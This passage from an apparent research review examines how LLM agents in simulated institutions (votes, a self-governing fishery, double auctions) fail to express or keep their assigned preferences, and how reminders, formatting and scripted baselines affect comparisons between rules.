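Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, measured initial failure and later loss separately. They sampled about 1,200 people from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, work, politics and family in dozens of countries. Each person became an agent with a short biography and a position (high, medium or low) on two scales. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and authority, to secular-rational ones, such as science and autonomy. The other runs from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (tolerance, trust and participation). Each agent also received a randomly chosen communication style.

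Agents from different cultural backgrounds then met in pairs to discuss one of 15 topics, such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. They held about 4,000 conversations, with each agent taking part in six on average. At every turn, an agent judged its partner's values, decided whether to adapt or defend its position, considered whether to adopt some of the partner's values, and wrote a reply of up to 30 words. After each conversation, the model summarized the arguments and estimated how far each participant's values had shifted. These summaries went into the agent's memory for later conversations.

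Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged each agent's values from what the agent had said. Under the strict criterion, an agent assigned to one end of a scale passed only if it leaned toward that end. Under the lenient criterion, it also passed if its position was balanced.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in the first two conversations, strict | 55.8% | 55.4% | 67.9% |
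| Failed in the first two conversations, lenient | 47.5% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| Drifted later, strict | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Drifted later, lenient | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Ended as traditional and survival-oriented (10.3% assigned) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Ended as balanced on both scales (19.8% assigned) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

By the strict measure, more than half the agents did not express their assigned values at the start, and only 2 to 6 percent drifted afterward. Across the population, moderate agents became scarcer, and the most common change was from traditional and balanced to traditional and survival-oriented. Several combinations that were rare in the survey sample, such as secular and survival-oriented, became more common.

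Most of this distortion seems to have been there from the start, although Atif and colleagues attribute it to repeated conversations. With GPT-4o, the share of traditional, survival-oriented agents ended 8 points above the assigned share, but fewer than 2 percent of agents drifted. With Gemini, the gap was 27 points, and fewer than 4 percent drifted. Even the first vote among these agents would therefore have had the wrong mix of voters.

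An instruction to be persuasive was the strongest predictor of failure, multiplying the odds by 3.3 to 5.0. Atif and colleagues suspect that the instruction makes a model use whatever arguments sound effective, whether or not they fit its assigned values. Agents with a balanced position on a scale also failed more often than those with a clear position.

When the researchers removed the biographies and gave 82 agents only their values, strict success rose from 44 to 71 percent for GPT-4o and from 45 to 68 percent for Gemini. This supports the earlier advice to also run a comparison without personas. But the 82 agents covered every combination of values equally, so they included fewer of the moderate agents that tended to fail, which may explain some of the improvement.

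The low drift rates are not a reason to ignore drift in longer runs. Agents had only about four conversations after the first two, so the strict rates correspond to a loss of roughly 0.5 to 1.6 percent per conversation. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of losing its preference in each round, the share still intact after $n$ rounds is

$$0.99^n$$

If each agent independently has a 1 percent chance of drifting in each round, the chance that a given agent has not drifted is 89 percent after 12 rounds but only 37 percent after 100. Drift is more likely to affect a committee, because the chance that none of its seven voters has drifted after 12 rounds is $0.99^{84}$, or 43 percent.

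The formula assumes a constant risk and no recovery. If agents that have lost their preference have a 4 percent chance of regaining it in each round, 91 percent are intact after 12 rounds, and the share levels off near 80 percent. Researchers can tell which pattern applies only by measuring at several points in a run.

### What one judge can tell from a transcript

The contrast between frequent initial failure and rare later loss depends heavily on how the judge scored the agents. The judge read an agent's entire history and, in a single reply, rated both the first two conversations, which made up about a third of the history, and the history as a whole. An agent that abandoned its values in its last conversation would still have expressed them in most of the text, so its overall rating might not change. The judge also saw the participant's details, which may have influenced both ratings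 in the same direction.

The judge's errors would also make initial failure look more common. On a sample of 40 conversations, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. It agreed much more with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35). An alternative judge, GPT-5.2, reached only 0.10.

If every agent expressed its values faithfully and the judge rated each scale correctly 75 percent of the time, 56 percent of the agents would pass a test that required a match on both scales. If the judge then repeated its mistakes when it rated the whole history, none of the agents would appear to drift. Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate. All three models shifted toward survival values, which random mistakes would not produce, although a biased judge could.

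The prompt also affected the drift rates. It restated the agent's biography and values at every turn and noted that values change only with time and repeated engagement, which may have reduced drift. But it also invited agents to consider adopting their partner's values, so some of the measured drift may be change that the experiment allowed.

A better test of whether agents lose their preferences later in a run would have the judge rate the first two and last two conversations separately, without knowing which were which. If payoffs are assigned, the researcher can avoid using a judge by offering the agent choices with known point values.

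### Why an agent might lose its preference

The oldest explanation for drift is that the prompt loses influence as the context grows. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), Li and coauthors found in 2024 significant drift from instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation. They suspected the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model gives some parts of its context more weight than others. The prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it becomes a smaller share of the text the model attends to. Li and coauthors tested Llama 2, which is now several generations old.

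Leins and colleagues found a similar decline in newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four models rated the symptoms visible in each set of four messages on a scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages. Repeating the persona slowed the fall, as one would expect if the prompt had been losing influence. But the student may simply have moved on to other subjects after describing a distracted morning, and a rater that saw only the latest four messages would record that as fewer symptoms.

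*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against gradual dilution as the cause of drift. The researchers used 57 real working sessions, mostly programming, some with thousands of steps. They asked models questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" after part of a session, and again after meaningless filler of the same length. Models tended to say they had no preferences after the filler, but more often named a favorite after the real session. In one session tested on 23 models, the real text lowered 17 models' scores for assistant-like answers by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Because the two texts were equally long, length alone can't explain the difference. Across all 57 sessions, the change was also present at the earliest checkpoint and shrank slightly afterward.

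The size of this effect is uncertain, because the average change across sessions was positive according to some of the five judge models but not others. The ranking of the tested models was more stable. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. The study measures the assistant's own manner of speaking. It does not test whether agents keep assigned preferences, because none of its agents had any.

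Agents may also drift because they return to the helpful assistant role they learned in post-training. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) hypothesizes, but does not test, that a model playing a client tends to "snap back" into giving advice. An agent with selfish payoffs could presumably go back to acting fairly in the same way.

In *The Assistant Axis*, the most detailed study of the assistant character, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found the opposite drift, away from the assistant. They had three open models play 275 roles and located a direction in the models' activations that separates the assistant from the other characters. They then tracked the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems or asked about AI consciousness.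 The models had no assigned role in these conversations, so the result doesn't directly show whether an agent with one would return to the assistant.

The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but it hardly predicted how far that position had changed since the previous reply. If this holds for agents with assigned payoffs, agents in an institution where members describe their hardships could take on a different character from agents in one where members exchange numerical bids, even after the same number of rounds.

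Agents also influence each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics between copies of one model and between different models. When a model debated a copy of itself, the two ended up with a recognizable way of talking specific to that model. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 24 percent closer together, measured by text similarity, than when each debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself.

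Most of these measurements concern style, but the debaters were also assigned positions and answered a questionnaire about their own stance after every turn. GPT, Gemini and Qwen agents usually moved toward neutrality whichever side they had to defend. Some GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it, while Grok kept an extreme stance. These shifts are closer to losing an assigned preference than changes in style are, although a stance on a questionnaire has no payoff attached. The questionnaire also doesn't show whether the partner persuaded the agent or the agent returned to its own leaning. Ko and Geiping found that models with no assigned side also settled at different stances, so both explanations are plausible.

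Part of the influence between agents comes from how the software formats a conversation. A chat model learns in training that messages labeled "user" come from someone else and messages labeled "assistant" are its own. If two agents share one transcript with fixed labels, one agent's messages may carry the wrong label. Luo and Laban use the term "echoing" for an agent taking over its partner's role. With a standard shared history, human annotators found echoing in 82 percent of sampled conversations between two copies of GPT-4o mini, and in 9 to 63 percent for the other pairings of the three models tested.

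Summaries may also cause drift. Long simulations often replace old messages with a shorter account, which may omit a payoff or describe a tactical concession as a change in preferences. In the World Values Survey simulation, the summaries included estimates of how each agent's values had shifted, so a wrong estimate could influence every later conversation. The researchers did not run a version with full transcripts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

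The closest evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, whose sessions included 169 points at which the software compressed the history. The average score changed by only 0.03 points. But a summary can preserve a model's manner of speaking and still omit the formula $38r + 42h - 380$, which the agent then can't recover. The researcher should keep the payoff schedule out of the text being summarized and have code insert it unchanged into every prompt.

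### Asking a copy of the agent

Questions during a run, like those before it, should go to a copy of the agent. Ding and colleagues copy the agent's state at the chosen point, question the copy and throw the answer away. For a language-model agent, the state is mostly text, so this is much easier than it would be with a person. For assigned payoffs, the procedure would be:

1. Before the run, put a fixed set of payoff choices to fresh copies of each agent and save the answers as a baseline.
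2. At chosen rounds, such as 1, 3, 6 and 12, save everything the agent's next call would contain, including its instructions, memory and messages.
3. Put each question to a separate copy of that saved state, saying that the agent alone decides.
4. Record the answers, discard the copies and continue the run from the saved state.
5. Compare the answers with the baseline and with the payoff schedule.

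The questions should not repeat the payoffs, because that would give the copy information the original may have lost. For example, a voter with the formula $15r + 5h - 50$ could be asked to choose between a budget with $3 million for roads and $8 million for clinics, and one with $5 million for roads and $3 million for clinics. The second budget is worth 5 points more to this voter. An agent that has begun to weigh roads and clinics equally would pick the first, since its total is higher. The code that asks the questions also needs its own random number generator, or the probes could change later draws in the main run.

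The filler comparison can be adapted too. Let $J$ be 1 if an answer follows the payoffs and 0 if it doesn't. For a set $P$ of questions at round $t$, the gap is

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(J^{\text{filler}}_{t,p} - J^{\text{real}}_{t,p}\right)$$

If copies follow the payoffs 95 percent of the time after filler and 80 percent after the real discussion, the content of the discussion accounts for the 15-point gap, and a shorter run with the same content might not prevent it. If both figures fall together as the run continues, the length of the run is the more likely cause.

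A few answers will change by chance. Suppose an agent answers 20 questions twice and five answers change, all of them away from its payoffs. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go that way once in 32 times. But a researcher who checks seven agents at six points makes 42 comparisons, so one such result could easily be luck. Asking the same saved state a second set of questions would help show whether the agent has drifted.

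*SPASM* uses a similar procedure with open questions. Luo and Laban ask an agent which principles guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They record the answers before the conversation. Before later turns, they make a separate call with the same instructions and the history so far, and ask again. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. Drift is the distance between the original answer $A^{(0)}$ and the later one $A^{(t)}$:

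$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}), E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

where $E$ is the embedding and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. This works for personas that have no numerical payoffs. But an answer can also change because the conversation has given the agent more to mention, and the embeddings of "I want the road" and "I want the clinic" may be close together. Fixed payoff choices are a better measure when the researcher has a schedule.

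Direct questions can also miss drift that affects behavior. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' answers to direct questions still fit their persona even as it faded from their ordinary conversation. The probes should therefore include at least one real ballot or bid with everyone else's actions fixed, as in the tests before the run.

### What reminders and other repairs achieve

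Leins and colleagues compared five ways of preventing the student persona from fading. The software repeated the whole persona, added a two-sentence reminder to follow it, or had another model write an instruction about the specific behaviors that had changed. It intervened on a fixed schedule or only when the ratings had moved by more than a set amount. Each intervention stayed in the agent's context for only one reply. Each condition had 200 conversations.

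| Intervention | Symptom score at first check | Score at last check | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when drift was detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, when drift was detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, when drift was detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

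The rates in the last column exclude the period before the first intervention. Waiting for signs of drift gave no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, and it didn't save interventions either. The benefit also faded quickly. With the whole persona on a fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between checks when the software had repeated it in between, and fell by 5.2 when it hadn't. (The second figure includes the steep early decline, so it exaggerates the contrast.)

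Even with specific instructions, the score fell by almost 8 points, and the fitted rates imply that about 6 of those were lost before the first intervention could take effect. Ding and colleagues also found that most change came early. Researchers should therefore show agents the payoffs again soon after the run begins, and then beside every decision.

The specific instructions did best partly because their author could see the symptom ratings that determined the final score. In a governance experiment, an instruction such as "You have become too willing to compromise, so hold out for A" would have the same drawback as an explicit decision rule. Repeating the payoff schedule word for word avoids that drawback.

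Ding and colleagues tried a single exchange of about 78 tokens (words or pieces of words), which they call an anchor. It reminded the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a one-line answer. Almost every model's score returned to near the top of the scale, with no detectable decay over the periods they tested. But the anchor nearly supplied the answers to the questions that followed, such as which programming language the model prefers. On unfamiliar formatting tasks, a placebo with the same structure but no mention of the persona worked equally well.

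The original text would do harm if used for an agent with assigned payoffs, because it states that the model has no preferences. A researcher could replace it with the payoff formula and a worked example using a budget that is not up for a vote. Nobody has shown that this version works, so it would need to be tested with the same probes as any other repair.

The history format is easier to fix. Luo and Laban store who said what without chat labels, then give each agent a version that marks its own messages as its own and the rest as its partner's. In their human checks, echoing disappeared for all nine model pairings. Drift on their three questions also fell in most cases, though by no more than 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 2. With seven voters, each agent's version should also name the other speakers so that the agent can tell them apart.

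Lu and colleagues can stop a model from leaving the assistant character by adjusting its activations whenever they fall below a threshold. If $h$ is the list of activations, $v$ the direction of the assistant and $\tau$ the threshold, the adjusted list is

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The method changes the activations only when $\langle h, v\rangle$, which measures how far they point toward the assistant, is below $\tau$. It cut harmful responses to prompts that assign a dangerous role by nearly 60 percent without reducing the models' scores on standard tests. An agent with assigned payoffs might need the opposite treatment, since keeping it close to the assistant could strengthen the default leanings that its payoffs have to outweigh.

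Fine-tuning can make a character less dependent on the prompt. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, trained three open models on transcripts of real school board, council and court meetings, then had them simulate the participants. A classifier tried to identify the speaker from each message. For GPT-OSS-120B, the classifier's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a meeting without fine-tuning, and by 5 with it. For Qwen 2.5 72B, accuracy fell by 10 points without fine-tuning and rose by 10 with it. Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse with fine-tuning, with a drop of 9 points instead of 4. The margins of error are wide, and the agents could see only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so the test provides little evidence about very long contexts.

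An agent can also sound like a council member without sharing that member's preferences. Merrill and Srivastava checked whether agents' votes matched the views they had expressed, and found that fine-tuning did not reliably improve the match. When the transcripts also labeled actions such as proposing a motion, the match fell from 89 to 70 percent for GPT-OSS and from 93 to 74 percent for Llama.

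### Giving every institution the same reminders

If drift is corrected under only one institution, the correction becomes part of the measured difference between institutions. This can happen by accident if the number of reminders, like a bonus for each message, depends on how much the agents talk. Reminders triggered by drift cause a subtler problem, because agents under the institution that disturbs preferences most would also get the most reminders. Since Leins and colleagues found no clear benefit from waiting for drift, a fixed rule for giving reminders is the better choice.

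The simplest fixed rule is to show each agent its own payoff schedule, in identical words, immediately before every speech, bid or ballot. Agents that speak more often will still see their schedules more often, but every agent will have just seen its payoffs when it acts. If the researcher changes the payoffs partway through a run, the reminder has to change in the same round, or it will undo the change.

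## Separating the effect of the rules from failures of the preferences

Tests and reminders reduce the number of agents that act against their payoffs, but some agents will still do so. Even if this happens equally often under every institution, the errors usually don't cancel out of the comparison, because a mistake that changes the result under one rule may not affect it under another.

Suppose that each of the three voters who like policy A best votes for B with probability 10 percent, independently of the others, and that the other four voters follow their payoffs. Under plurality rule A leads by a single vote, so it wins only if all three stick with it. This happens $0.9^3$, or 72.9 percent, of the time. Otherwise B wins. Average efficiency rises from 57 percent to

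$$0.729 \times 56.6\% + 0.271 \times 100\% = 68.4\%$$

Under pairwise majority, B beats A with or without these mistakes, so efficiency stays at 100 percent. The gap between the two rules shrinks from 43 points to 32. If the error rate is $\varepsilon$, the gap is $43.4\,(1-\varepsilon)^3$ points, which is 22 at an error rate of 20 percent and 5 at 50 percent.

The direction of the mistakes matters as much as their number:

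| Who errs, 10 percent of the time | Plurality | Pairwise majority | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 57% | 100% | 43 |
| The three who like A best put B first | 68% | 100% | 32 |
| The other four put A first | 57% | 85% | 28 |
| The three who like A best put C first | 56% | 99% | 43 |

In the third row, the four voters might lean toward A because the town already planned to build the road. One such mistake is enough for A to beat both other policies four to three, so this time the errors change the result under pairwise majority but not under plurality. Knowing that the agents followed their payoffs 90 percent of the time is therefore not enough to determine how far off the comparison is. The researcher can work this out by running the measured errors through each rule, as in the table.

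### When the rules weaken the preferences

Error rates may also differ between institutions, because the rules can change how closely agents follow their assigned payoffs. Suppose the researcher compares a silent plurality vote with one that follows a long discussion. In silence, each A supporter votes for B 10 percent of the time. The discussion brings out the model's leaning toward compromise, and the rate rises to 50 percent. Efficiency is 68 percent without discussion and 95 percent with it, but the gain comes from A supporters voting against their assigned payoffs, each giving up 30 points and receiving nothing in return. The 95 percent accurately describes what these agents did, but it is poor evidence that discussion would help a committee whose members want what the schedule specifies. Such a committee might still choose A after a long discussion.

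Wording can have the same effect. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents cooperated more when the instructions were moralized than when they were neutral, although the payoffs were the same. Formatting mattered even more. Every agent's persona described it as strategic and payoff-maximizing, but the persona was written as prose, a bullet list or a table. Against a partner that always cooperated, an agent earned 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Agents given the table earned 2 points a round more than agents given the prose, so they must have defected in almost every round while the others almost always cooperated. Fear of retaliation can be a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't explain this difference, because both groups had the same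 reason to fear it.

When two agents played each other, those given the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the prose. The same change of format changed the cooperation rate by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the layout of the history of play had little effect on the main outcomes. Researchers can't know beforehand which of these details will matter for a given model, so this is another reason to keep the descriptions of the institutions alike in layout as well as tone.

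### A fishery whose members write the laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, compared institutions and studied how agents respond to the form of a vote. In the simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and starves if it runs out of both catch and savings. In the self-governing version, the agents also discuss rules, write them as short computer programs, preview their effects and vote on them. A rule that wins a majority runs automatically in later rounds.

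Rehm tested eight models with five runs each, so every condition had 40 runs. A run counted as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved:

| Lake | Without self-government | With self-government |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fish for everyone | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough, if agents save early | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few fish for five agents | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Self-government seems to have helped when fish were plentiful, but the evidence is weak. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) was 0.035 for this comparison alone and 0.211 after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. Five of the eight models did better with self-government and one did worse.

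On the poorest lake, Rehm also let a single agent enact laws without a vote. Six runs succeeded under this dictator (15.0 percent), compared with one under majority vote (2.5 percent). The difference could be chance (p = 0.062), and all six successes came from two models. The dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws, 3.27 per run compared with 3.73, so the two conditions differed in more than who decided.

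The success measure does not distinguish runs that kept every member from runs that removed some by law, because removal did not count against a run. The only success under majority vote on the poorest lake came from a law that removed four of the five agents, including the one that wrote it. Letting the agents reason at length and starting the group with a treasury of 100 units each raised the success rate to 27.5 percent. All eleven successes with longer reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the eleven with the treasury kept all five. A payoff schedule would have separated these cases, because it would have required deciding how much worse removal is than staying.

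Voting usually prevented removal. On the poorest lake, the agents proposed 147 laws that could remove members and passed five. To find out why, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and had agents vote on altered versions of it. When the preview named an agent whom the law would remove at once, 8.3 percent of ballots approved the law. When the law would remove the agent only if the stock later fell to 10, so that the preview showed no effect, 54.7 percent did. Majority rule magnifies this difference. If five voters decided independently at these rates, the first version would pass 0.5 percent of the time and the second 59 percent.

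This difference doesn't prove that the agents lacked stable preferences, because the two versions have different consequences. Suppose staying in the fishery is worth 100 points to an agent and the law's catch limits are worth 10. The agent should reject a law that removes it now, but accept one that has a 5 percent chance of removing it later. A follow-up experiment separated the delay from the name:

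| Share of ballots approving | No name shown | Name shown |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal later, if the stock falls | 55.0% | 33.0% |

The delay affected approval more than the name did. Naming the agent reduced approval of a later removal by 38.6 points when the voter was the one named, but by only 5.5 when it was someone else, and a self-interested voter should care whether they are the one named. Rehm's clearest evidence that form alone matters is that voters approved the deferred removal on 74.3 percent of ballots when they saw a one-sentence summary and on 35.4 percent when they saw the program's code instead. The law was the same in both cases, and more of the voters who saw the code mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not simply overlooked it.

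In another set of ballots, Rehm placed a note before the proposal. On the poorest lake, agents voted for their own removal 34 percent of the time with no note, 2.5 percent with a note about self-interest and 91 percent with a note about duty to the community. Rehm's abstract attributes the swing to a single sentence, but each note was a short paragraph. The duty note also endorsed removal and promised a reward, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper bound. The ballots had no assigned payoffs, so the notes supplied most of the voters' preferences. An institution's charter that appeals to duty could also supply preferences unintentionally.

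All of this makes the ranking of majority vote and dictatorship less certain. The way a ballot presents a law can affect only majority vote, because a dictator needs nobody's approval. With a different preview of the law, majority vote might have come out ahead, even with the same agents holding the power to decide. A researcher should therefore assign payoffs, including one for being removed, and run the vote with several previews. If the dictator does better with every preview, the result is evidence about who should decide, but if the ranking changes with the preview, the result is about ballot design.

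### Reporting the runs

The main result should cover every planned run, even those in which agents ignored their payoffs. Medical researchers similarly analyze patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it. Including every run keeps the groups comparable and lets readers see how the institution performed given the agents' actual behavior.

The next step is to break the results down by how closely the agents followed their assigned payoffs, as measured before the runs using each institution's own prompt. For example, if the A supporters' error rate is 10 percent with one model and 2 percent with another, the expected gap between the two voting rules is 32 points for the first model and 41 for the second. If the gap grows toward the benchmark as errors become rarer, this suggests that the errors were hiding an effect of the rules. If the gap shrinks, the errors may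 have produced it.

It is tempting to repair the data after the run by discarding agents that failed. This is safe only if the failures are pure chance. Suppose two rules produce exactly the same outcomes on the same 100 payoff profiles. Efficiency is 90 percent on the 50 profiles where the agents' interests are similar and 50 percent on the 50 where they conflict, for an average of 70. One of the rules involves a long debate, and in 30 of the runs with conflicting interests the debate makes an agent fail a payoff test at the end. If the researcher drops those runs, the average under that rule becomes

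$$\frac{50 \times 90 + 20 \times 50}{70} = 78.6\%$$

The debate appears to add almost 9 points, although it changed no outcome. Dropping the same 30 profiles under the other rule would make the two averages equal again, but the result would then apply mainly to groups that agree. Failures measured during a run, such as drift, are therefore better treated as another outcome of the institution and reported beside efficiency.

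On each ballot, Rehm also asked whether the voter saw an ethical cost, but did not adjust for the answer in the analysis because the notes could have changed it. All seven runs with a first removal in rounds 0 to 2 succeeded, while only one of the six with a first removal in round 6 or later did. Early removal may have saved those groups, but groups healthy enough to legislate early may also have been likely to survive anyway.

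One set of payoffs, one prompt and one model are a narrow basis for ranking the rules. In the seven-voter example, moving one voter from the group that likes A best to the group that likes B best gives B three first-choice votes, and both rules then choose B. The 43-point gap comes from one payoff profile, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with many profiles, ideally drawn at random. Ye and colleagues recommend testing several reasonable prompt wordings instead of just two. Claims about language-model agents in general require several model families. Ye and colleagues also recommend stronger checks for policy claims than for exploratory ones, which helps keep the cost manageable.

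More runs with the same few models do not make up for a shortage of models. In Rehm's follow-up experiment, delaying an unnamed removal raised approval by 40 points. The p-value for this difference is $5 \times 10^{-51}$ if each matched set of ballots counts as a separate observation, but 0.016 if each of the eight models does, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The smaller p-value is good evidence about those eight models, but the larger one is more relevant to whether another model would behave the same way.

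### Why not use a program?

If an agent always does what its payoffs require, a short program could take its place. For sincere voting on three fixed policies this objection is correct. A few lines of code give the 57 and 100 percent at no cost, and a language model that reproduces them adds nothing. But this is also a reason to run such programs next to the language models. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the average outcomes of scripted agents under two rules, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ those of language models. Then

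$$M_2 - M_1 = (S_2 - S_1) + \big[(M_2 - S_2) - (M_1 - S_1)\big]$$

The term in round brackets is the effect of the rules on agents that follow the script. The term in square brackets is the amount that the models' departures from the script add to or subtract from that effect. In the example with 10 percent errors, the observed gap of 31.6 points is 43.4 from the rules minus 11.8 from the errors. The researcher can also replace one type of voter at a time with scripted agents. If replacing the three A supporters lowers plurality's efficiency back to 57 percent, they were the source of the errors.

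Even simpler programs show how much a market's rules can do by themselves. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a double auction with programs that made random offers. Sunder (2023) explains in *The importance of structural rationality* that each seller picked any price between its cost and $200, and each buyer picked any price between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and did not try to maximize profit. The market was still about 99 percent efficient, practically the same as with a class of mostly MBA students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

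The only trace of a preference in these traders is that they never make an offer that would lose them money. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that without this restriction, efficiency fell below 90 percent and prices no longer converged. Sunder considers the restriction almost indistinguishable from the budget limits that a market imposes. But a real market can stop buyers only from spending money they don't have, not from paying more than an item is worth to them, because that value is private. So even the zero-intelligence traders had assigned payoffs that minimally constrained their offers.

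Ladley explains how to use traders that act at random as a baseline. The rules alone can produce any effect that appears with these traders, and any other effect must depend at least partly on what traders do. For instance, human traders' profits moved slightly closer to the theoretical values from day to day, but the random traders' profits did not, which suggests that people were using memory or strategy.

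Not every institution does so much of the work. If both sides in Chupilkin's bilateral bargaining had chosen random prices up to 100 without risking a loss, a buyer with value $v$ paired with a seller whose cost $c$ was lower would have traded with probability

$$\frac{(v-c)^2}{2v\,(100-c)}$$

With Chupilkin's values and costs, such traders would realize only about 18 percent of the possible gains. If everyone offered exactly their own value or cost, they would realize 84 percent. Random pairing often matches the wrong buyers and sellers, so this is the highest share possible without someone trading at a loss. The language models realized 56 percent, which is much better than chance, but they still missed many possible trades.

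The same script helps explain the call market's 32-point lead over bargaining. Traders who offered their exact values and costs would realize 100 percent in the call market, so about 16 points of the lead come from the pairing rule and about 16 from how the models traded. The trading part does not necessarily reflect a failure of preferences, since a seller that seeks a profit by asking for more than its cost departs from the script but pursues its payoffs. The tests from before the run are still needed to distinguish such behavior from a failure of preferences.

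Language models are useful when the researcher can't list the possible actions in advance. Rehm's agents made 2,171 valid proposals in the main self-governing runs, whereas scripted agents could have chosen only among laws that someone had already written. The agent that wrote the law that removed four agents described it as a lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. A voter that wants to stay in the group has to notice this. A payoff schedule can fix what agents want, but it doesn't determine what they overlook, how they argue, what they propose or whom they believe.

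Agents' strategies can also make an institution work worse. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated Smith's double auction with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, who took turns at random for up to 300 turns per round. GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by one cent and mostly waited until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed, and many rounds ended before they could trade. They realized between 36 and 67 percent of the possible gains, depending on the round. Gode and Sunder's random traders can't stall this way, although their markets were different, so the two results are not directly comparable. The GPT-5.4 agents may have wanted profit but been bad at judging when to accept an offer. Running random traders through the same 300 turns would show how much the agents' waiting reduced their gains.

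### Claims about people and claims about AI agents

A comparison like this can support conclusions about how people would fare under the rules or about how AI agents would. Conclusions about people need human data, because similar average results can hide different behavior. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) compared models with 40 people who had played a seller in 60 rounds of an auction. In the auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, but the seller can set a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept. Each model simulated 40 agents with the demographic profiles of real people.

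| | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.8 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 8.2 | 34.1 |

The profits were nearly the same, but the models' prices varied much less. People also raised their reserve price from about 16 with one bidder to 40 with ten, whereas the models kept theirs between about 20 and 26 once there were at least four bidders. A researcher who used these models to predict how sellers respond to more bidders would get the wrong answer.

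Feng and colleagues describe the models as more rational than the people, which is only partly right. For a seller that wants only profit, the best reserve price $r$ satisfies

$$r = \frac{1 - F(r)}{f(r)}$$

where $F(r)$ is the probability that a bidder values the item at $r$ or less and $f$ is the corresponding density. The number of bidders doesn't appear, so a seller should ignore it. The models did so only beyond four bidders, and all three raised their prices between one bidder and four. For the two distributions in the experiment, the formula gives about 42 and 63, well above what any of the models charged. They resembled neither people nor ideal profit-maximizers.

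Showing GPT-4o the first 30 rounds of a person's decisions brought its later prices much closer to that person's, with a standard deviation of 21.9. This helps fill in data for people and rules the researcher has already observed, but it doesn't show that the model would predict people's behavior under a new rule. An agent that imitates a person may also stop following its assigned payoffs, so the researcher has to choose between imitating people and controlling preferences. All three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

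More recent models don't automatically behave like people either. Struski and colleagues compared their markets with Smith's original session, using the spread of prices around the predicted $2.00 as a percentage of that price:

| | Spread, round 1 | Spread, round 5 | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's subjects | 11.8 | 3.5 | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 79% | 91% |
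| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 47% | 67% |

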